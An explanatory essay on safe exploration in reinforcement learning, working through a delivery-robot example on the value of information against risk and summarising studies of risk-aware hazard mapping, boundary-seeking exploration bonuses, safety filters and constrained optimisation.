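The theorem also assumes that the agent can sample any action in any state, which in practice requires a simulator or very flexible resets. In the experiment, a simulated robot learned to avoid the walls and an obstacle in a small room over two million episodes, each from a random starting position. A Q-learning agent that used only unmarked actions then reached a goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary Q-learning agent reached it in 49 of 100, both after 20,000 episodes and after 50,000. But the comparison doesn't count the two million episodes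 in which the first agent had already learned where the walls were.

A bounded number of failures is acceptable if the agent can survive each one, the damage costs little, and nobody is harmed without their consent. Three damaged shelves may be acceptable in return for 17 safe short cuts. The bound doesn't help a robot that a single crash would destroy, although other robots could learn from its crash.

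The number of hazards matters too. The simulated room had 28,224 combinations of state and action, and the method learns about each separately. If one in a hundred caused damage directly, the robot could crash 282 times. Rare disasters are even harder to learn about, because an action that fails once in a million uses will look safe for about a million uses on average.

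## How much risk is information worth?

A robot has a known delivery route that earns 4 points a day. Nobody has tried a second route, but the robot's owner thinks there is a 90% chance that it is safe, in which case it earns 10 points a day. Otherwise the first trip wrecks the robot, which ends the task and brings a penalty of 1,000 points. One successful trip would show that the route is safe.

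With n days left, the expected score is 0.9 × 10n − 0.1 × 1,000 = 9n − 100 points from trying the new route and 4n from the known one. Trying the new route is better if 5n is greater than 100, which means at least 21 days must be left. If trying it is worthwhile, the robot should do so on the first day, because each day of delay loses 5 points on average.

Now suppose a drone can check the new route first, but using it deducts 30 points. The robot takes the new route if it is safe and the known one if not, so its expected score is 0.9 × 10n + 0.1 × 4n − 30 = 9.4n − 30.

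| Days left | Known route | Try blindly | Inspect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | −55 | 17 |
| 6 | 24 | −46 | 26.4 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 158 |
| 21 | 84 | 89 | 167.4 |
| 100 | 400 | 800 | 910 |

Inspecting beats trying blindly by 70 + 0.4n points, however many days (n) are left. It also beats the known route when at least 6 days are left, but with 5 days left the known route is better.

### Horizon, penalty and limit

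The next table shows the highest chance of a wreck at which trying blindly still breaks even.

| Days left | Penalty of 1,000 | Penalty of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 30% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 30% |

A long horizon can therefore make a robot with a fixed penalty quite reckless. The risk it accepts never reaches 60%, because at 60% the new route earns no more on average than the known one, even before the penalty.

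Discounting shortens the horizon. If the work goes on forever and the robot discounts with γ = 0.95, a point a day is worth 20 points now, the same as 20 days without discounting. A robot with a lower γ never tries the new route, however many years of work lie ahead. Sharing knowledge makes trying the route more worthwhile. If one robot in a fleet of ten tries it on the first day, and the others switch to it on the second day if it is safe, the trial is worthwhile when the work lasts at least 3 days.

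A limit of 5% on the risk of any single decision rules out the blind attempt, however large n is. With 1,000 days left, the robot gives up an average of 4,900 points by not trying the route. If the limit applies instead to the average risk over many tasks, the robot can toss a coin to decide whether to try the route, which lowers the average risk from 10% to 5%.

Inspection changes what the limit allows, because the robot stays out if the drone finds a hazard. The inspection doesn't have to be perfect. If the drone never raises a false alarm but misses a fifth of hazards, the risk after a clean report is 2.2%. Even if it misses 47% of them, the risk is just below 5%.

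### The value of knowing

A perfect inspection is worth at most the difference in value between the best plan with it and the best plan without it. In the example, this is 5.4n points for periods of up to 20 days and 100 + 0.4n points for longer periods. Information is worth nothing if it would not change the robot's choice.

*Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013) builds this idea into a learning rule. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the true value of each action. For each value an action might have, the agent calculates how much it would gain by knowing that value was the true one. The gain is zero unless the knowledge would make the agent switch to another action. The agent then picks the action with the highest sum of expected value and expected gain.

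The rule suits actions the agent can try and then abandon, but it can go wrong when a bad result is final. Suppose the robot has 10 days left and has to choose one route for all of them. The new route has an expected value of −10. There is a 90% chance of learning that it is safe, which would gain the robot 60 points over the known route, so the expected gain is 54. Adding this to the expected value gives 44, which is higher than the known route's 40, so the rule selects the new route even though it is much worse on average. This happens because the rule counts the value of knowledge that the robot could get only by taking the risk.

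The rule can also undervalue exploration. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, notes that it looks only one step ahead and may miss much of what the agent could learn from an action. For example, a robot that climbs a hill to get a view learns little from the first step.

Agents don't necessarily learn when a test is worth the reward it gives up. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), a language model answered questions about data files whose format it could only guess from the file name. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code without testing, and every test or run reduced the final reward by some factor. After reinforcement learning, the model always tested first, even when a test reduced the reward more than a run did. A second version also received probabilities for each format from a small predictor trained on the same files.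 It adapted to the size of the reductions, and its average reward was 0.268 instead of 0.259. A failed run did no lasting damage in this task, so always testing first was only slightly wasteful.

### When exploring is the whole job

Some robots are built to gather information. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studies one that maps hazards in places such as collapsed buildings and damaged nuclear plants. The most informative path may also be the most likely to destroy the robot, which would then send back no more observations.

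The map is a grid, and the robot has a probability q that each cell contains a hazard. It measures its uncertainty about a cell by the entropy −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), in units called nats. Entropy is zero when the robot is certain and 0.69 when the odds are even. The information gain of a path is the expected drop in entropy from observing its cells. The risk R is the chance that a hazard destroys the robot on the way:

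R = 1 − Π(1 − q · ℓ)

where ℓ, the lethality, is the chance that a hazard destroys a robot that enters its cell, and Π multiplies over the cells on the path. For three cells with q = 10% and ℓ = 0.7, R is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%.

The robot takes the path with the highest score:

score = B − η · w(R), with w(R) = exp(−(−ln R)^α)

The function w, which comes from research on how people treat probabilities, distorts the risk. With α = 1, w(R) equals R. With α = 0.5, a risk of 1% counts as 12%, and a risk of 50% counts as 43%. B is the information gain, calculated with the same kind of distortion when α differs from 1. The distortion affects which path the robot chooses, but not its beliefs or its real chance of failing on a given path.

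The weight η sets how much information a robot is worth. With η = 2 and α = 1, certain destruction subtracts 2 nats, about as much information as the robot would gain by learning the state of three cells that each had even odds.

If one path is both more informative and riskier than another, the preference switches at

η* = (difference in B)/(difference in w(R))

Below η* the robot takes the more informative path, and above it the safer one. Suppose one path offers 3 nats at a risk of 30% and the other offers 2 nats at 10%. With α = 1, η* is 1/0.2 = 5. If α falls to 0.5 and the information advantage stays at 1 nat, the robot treats the risks as 33% and 22%, so η* rises to about 8.7. The robot now takes the riskier path at weights between 5 and 8.7, where it previously took the safer one. But if the choice is between a risk of 1% and no risk, the same change in α lowers η* from 100 to 8.5.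 A low α therefore makes the robot more wary of rare hazards but not more cautious in general. The paper likewise finds that η* can rise or fall as α changes.

### What a lost robot buys

Srivastava and colleagues tested the rule in simulation on 15-by-15 grids, with 40 deployments per run. The robot followed its chosen path cell by cell. If a hazard or a mechanical breakdown stopped it, it observed none of the remaining cells, and the next deployment started from the base. The sensor detected 90% of hazards and raised a false alarm in 5% of safe cells. All versions used the same planner, sensor and beliefs, and differed only in how they scored paths.

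The first of three baselines maximised ordinary information gain and ignored risk, the second subtracted ηR from the gain, and the third maximised the gain among paths with R at or below a limit. The first stage had 13,600 runs, with a hazard in 10% of cells and a lethality of 0.7. The table gives averages per run.

| Scoring rule | Information gained (nats) | Robots lost | Lost to hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
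| Information only | 41.7 | 21.2 | 14.6 |
| Information minus 2R | 38.9 | 16.2 | 8.0 |
| New rule, α = 1, η = 2 | 38.9 | 16.1 | 8.0 |
| New rule, α = 0.8, η = 2 | 18.5 | 11.8 | 3.2 |
| Limit of 35% on each path | 8.2 | 10.0 | 1.3 |

The simple penalty gave up 7% of the information and saved almost half of the robots that hazards would have destroyed. Moving up the table, each extra robot lost yields less additional information. Going from the limit to the new rule with α = 0.8 yields about 5.6 extra nats per extra robot lost. The next step, to α = 1, yields about 4.8, and the last, to ignoring risk altogether, yields only 0.6. Few designers would accept losing a robot for 0.6 nats unless robots are very cheap.

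The limit did badly here because it restricts each path separately, so the robot can't balance a risky trip with safe ones. If the robot assigns every unexplored cell a 10% chance of a hazard, a path through six of them has a risk of 35.3%, which exceeds the limit. The robot then stays near home, where it still breaks down. Nearly nine of the ten losses in the last row were mechanical. The main analysis left out settings under which the robot hardly explored, including some of the tighter limits.

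A second stage of 36,000 runs varied the layout, number and lethality of the hazards, and the pattern was similar. Ignoring risk yielded 44.2 nats and lost 19.9 robots, while the simple penalty yielded 41.7 nats and lost 15.2 robots. The new rule with α = 0.5 and η = 1 yielded 31.8 nats and lost 13.4 robots.

These results support penalizing risk, but they give weaker support for distorting it. With α = 1, the new rule and the simple penalty have identical formulas, so the small differences between their results can't come from the distortion. Srivastava and colleagues present their rule as a way to reach other compromises, and don't claim that it beats the simple penalty everywhere. They recommend using simulations to help choose α and η for each mission.

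Losing a robot also matters little in this setup, because another is always ready at the base. A mission with only one robot is closer to the untried route, where no further attempts are possible after the first failure.

### Paying an agent to walk the boundary

Another approach is to send the agent to places it knows moderately well, where it can still learn something and will probably be able to get back. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (March 2026), Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues train an agent in a simulator that is reliable in some regions and unreliable in others. They then freeze the policy so they can test it thoroughly before using it to collect real-world data. The designer chooses a target level of uncertainty, U_mid, low enough that the agent should be able to recover from surprises.

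The obvious reward is a bonus for being near that level, but an agent can collect it by parking at one spot on the boundary. SOOPER's exploration bonus, which also rewards uncertainty, shrinks as the model improves, but a frozen policy can't respond to what it learns. Roknilamouki and colleagues therefore reward movement:

bonus = a · ⟨∇U, step⟩ + b · ⟨W∇U, step⟩

∇U points in the direction of fastest-rising uncertainty, and W rotates it by 90 degrees, so W∇U points along the boundary. The brackets measure how far the step goes in each direction, scaled by the steepness of U. The weight a is positive below the target level and negative above it, so the first term draws the agent to the boundary from either side. The weight b is largest on the boundary, where the second term rewards the agent for travelling along it.

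The first term can't keep the agent moving by itself. It works like height on a hill. The agent loses on the way down whatever it gained on the way up, so a full lap earns nothing. Roknilamouki and colleagues prove that this term nearly cancels out of the long-run average if steps are small. The agent then maximises the task reward plus its progress along the boundary. How much time it spends there depends on how fast it can travel and how much reward it could earn elsewhere.

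In the experiment, the agent was a point moving around a square, with an uncertain region between the start and the goal. Each episode ended when the agent reached the goal or after 60 steps. At full speed, the agent could have crossed the square in about eight steps, but it first circled the uncertain region and headed for the goal near the end of the episode. By the end of training, it spent over three quarters of its time on the boundary and reached the goal in nearly every episode, and its rate of unsafe moves had fallen to zero in all five runs. An agent with the simpler bonus went almost straight to the goal.

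The agent could divide its time this way because its input included the time elapsed and because waiting barely reduced the goal's value. The discount factor was 0.99999999, so the goal was worth almost as much at step 60 as at step 8. With a factor of 0.95, a 50-step delay would have cut its value by 92%, and the agent would have had a strong reason to leave earlier.

However, the bonus rewards travel rather than information, so the agent earns as much for a second lap as for the first, even if the second teaches the designer much less. The researchers also wrote the uncertainty function by hand, so the experiment doesn't test what happens if the agent misjudges where the unreliable region begins. In more than two dimensions, the agent can move along the boundary in many directions, and it may keep repeating one narrow loop.

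### A small penalty behind a filter

A designer can set a low penalty for dangerous attempts if something else prevents the damage. In *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments* (November 2025), Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues trained a robot to map an area full of obstacles. At each step the robot chose one of the eight neighbouring cells or stayed put. A safety filter checked the choice against the robot's map and, if the move would cause a collision, replaced it with the feasible move closest in direction to the original choice. The robot's laser scanner had already seen the neighbouring cells, so checking them took almost no extra effort.

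The robot earned a point for each newly discovered cell and 100 points for mapping 98% of the area. Whenever the filter intervened, the robot lost a point and got no credit for discoveries on that step. It also got a small penalty for making no progress. When it found nothing new, it got a reward for approaching large unexplored areas.

Calzolari and colleagues compared four versions of this reward, each with and without the penalty for interventions, in 100 random simulated areas. With the full reward, the robot typically mapped 95% of the area in about 605 steps and over 99% in 1,000. With only the final bonus and no penalty, it mapped 6.7% in 1,000 steps. The robot generally needed fewer interventions with the penalty, but it never learned to do without the filter. The reward for discoveries also mattered a great deal. With just the penalty and the final bonus, the robot mapped less than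 60% in 1,000 steps, and its results varied widely between areas.

The full version also ran on a four-legged robot in a laboratory, with blocks as obstacles. In ten arenas measuring 4 by 5 metres, the robot typically mapped over 95% of the area in 13 moves.

A penalty of one point would be far too low for a real collision. It works here because the filter prevents collisions as long as the map is right, so the penalty only has to teach the robot not to waste moves. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) likewise notes that penalising corrections encourages safe behaviour but doesn't enforce it during training. It adds that a constant penalty doesn't depend on how unsafe the proposed action was, and describes one that grows with the size of the correction.

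### Who sets the exchange rate?

One answer is for the designer to set a penalty for failure and let the agent work out how much risk to take. The robot then tries the new route when enough work remains, and inspects it when doing so gives up little enough reward. But the right penalty is hard to choose. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020) observes that failed trials are informative but that rewards which account for them are hard to design. With 100 days left, the robot should try the new route if the penalty for a wreck is 4,000 points and avoid it if the penalty is 6,000. An owner who can't choose between those two figures hasn't defined the penalty precisely enough to settle whether the robot should try the route.

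The other answer is to limit the chance of failure and have the algorithm find the penalty needed to meet that limit. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) does this for a simulated Mars rover whose shorter paths pass more rocks. The designer sets the maximum chance of a crash and doesn't have to put a value on the rover.

But the cap still implies a penalty for a wreck, which depends on how useful the risky action is. For the untried route, a robot under an average limit of 5% is indifferent between the routes when the penalty is 50n points, where n is the number of days left. The penalty is therefore 5,000 points with 100 days left and 50,000 with 1,000. If the robot could be replaced for 1,000 points, the cap wastes a lot of money. If a wreck might injure somebody, the owner may want this, because the protection doesn't weaken when the deliveries become more profitable.

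Economists have had the same argument about pollution. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, summarises his 1974 result. When a regulator doesn't know what it will cost firms to pollute less, a tax fixes the price of pollution but leaves the amount uncertain, and a cap does the reverse. The tax is better if the cost of preventing each extra unit of pollution rises faster than the harm each extra unit does, and the cap is better if the harm rises faster.

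For robots, Weitzman's argument favours a penalty for each damaged shelf, since the tenth costs about as much to repair as the first. It favours a cap if the company has only three robots, or if a regulator will close the site after the third accident. The analogy isn't exact, because in Weitzman's model costs change smoothly, while a robot often has to choose between a few distinct routes.

A cap can also limit the number of failures. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm for tuning machines when a failed trial is a nuisance but not a disaster. The algorithm has a fixed number of trials and a smaller number of permitted failures. Before each trial, it sets a minimum probability of success. This minimum falls gradually towards 1% while trials succeed and rises towards 99% after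 a failure, with a larger rise when fewer permitted failures remain. By the paper's formula, a failure raises a minimum of 7% to about 13% if nine permitted failures remain, but to almost 99% if only one remains.

The algorithm therefore takes its risks early, when a discovery can still improve many later trials, and becomes cautious once it has used up its budget of failures. On a standard six-dimensional test problem with 100 trials and 10 permitted failures, its best result fell short of the optimum by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.14 and 0.33 for two methods that ignored the budget and had to stop once it ran out. However, results varied widely between repeated runs.

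The owner of the untried route could use both a penalty and a limit. Weitzman notes that a fixed price combined with a floor and a ceiling on quantity can do better than a price or a cap alone, since each is a special case of the combination. A fleet owner could deduct 1,000 points per wreck, so that each robot weighs the risk against the days it has left, and halt all blind attempts after the second wreck.
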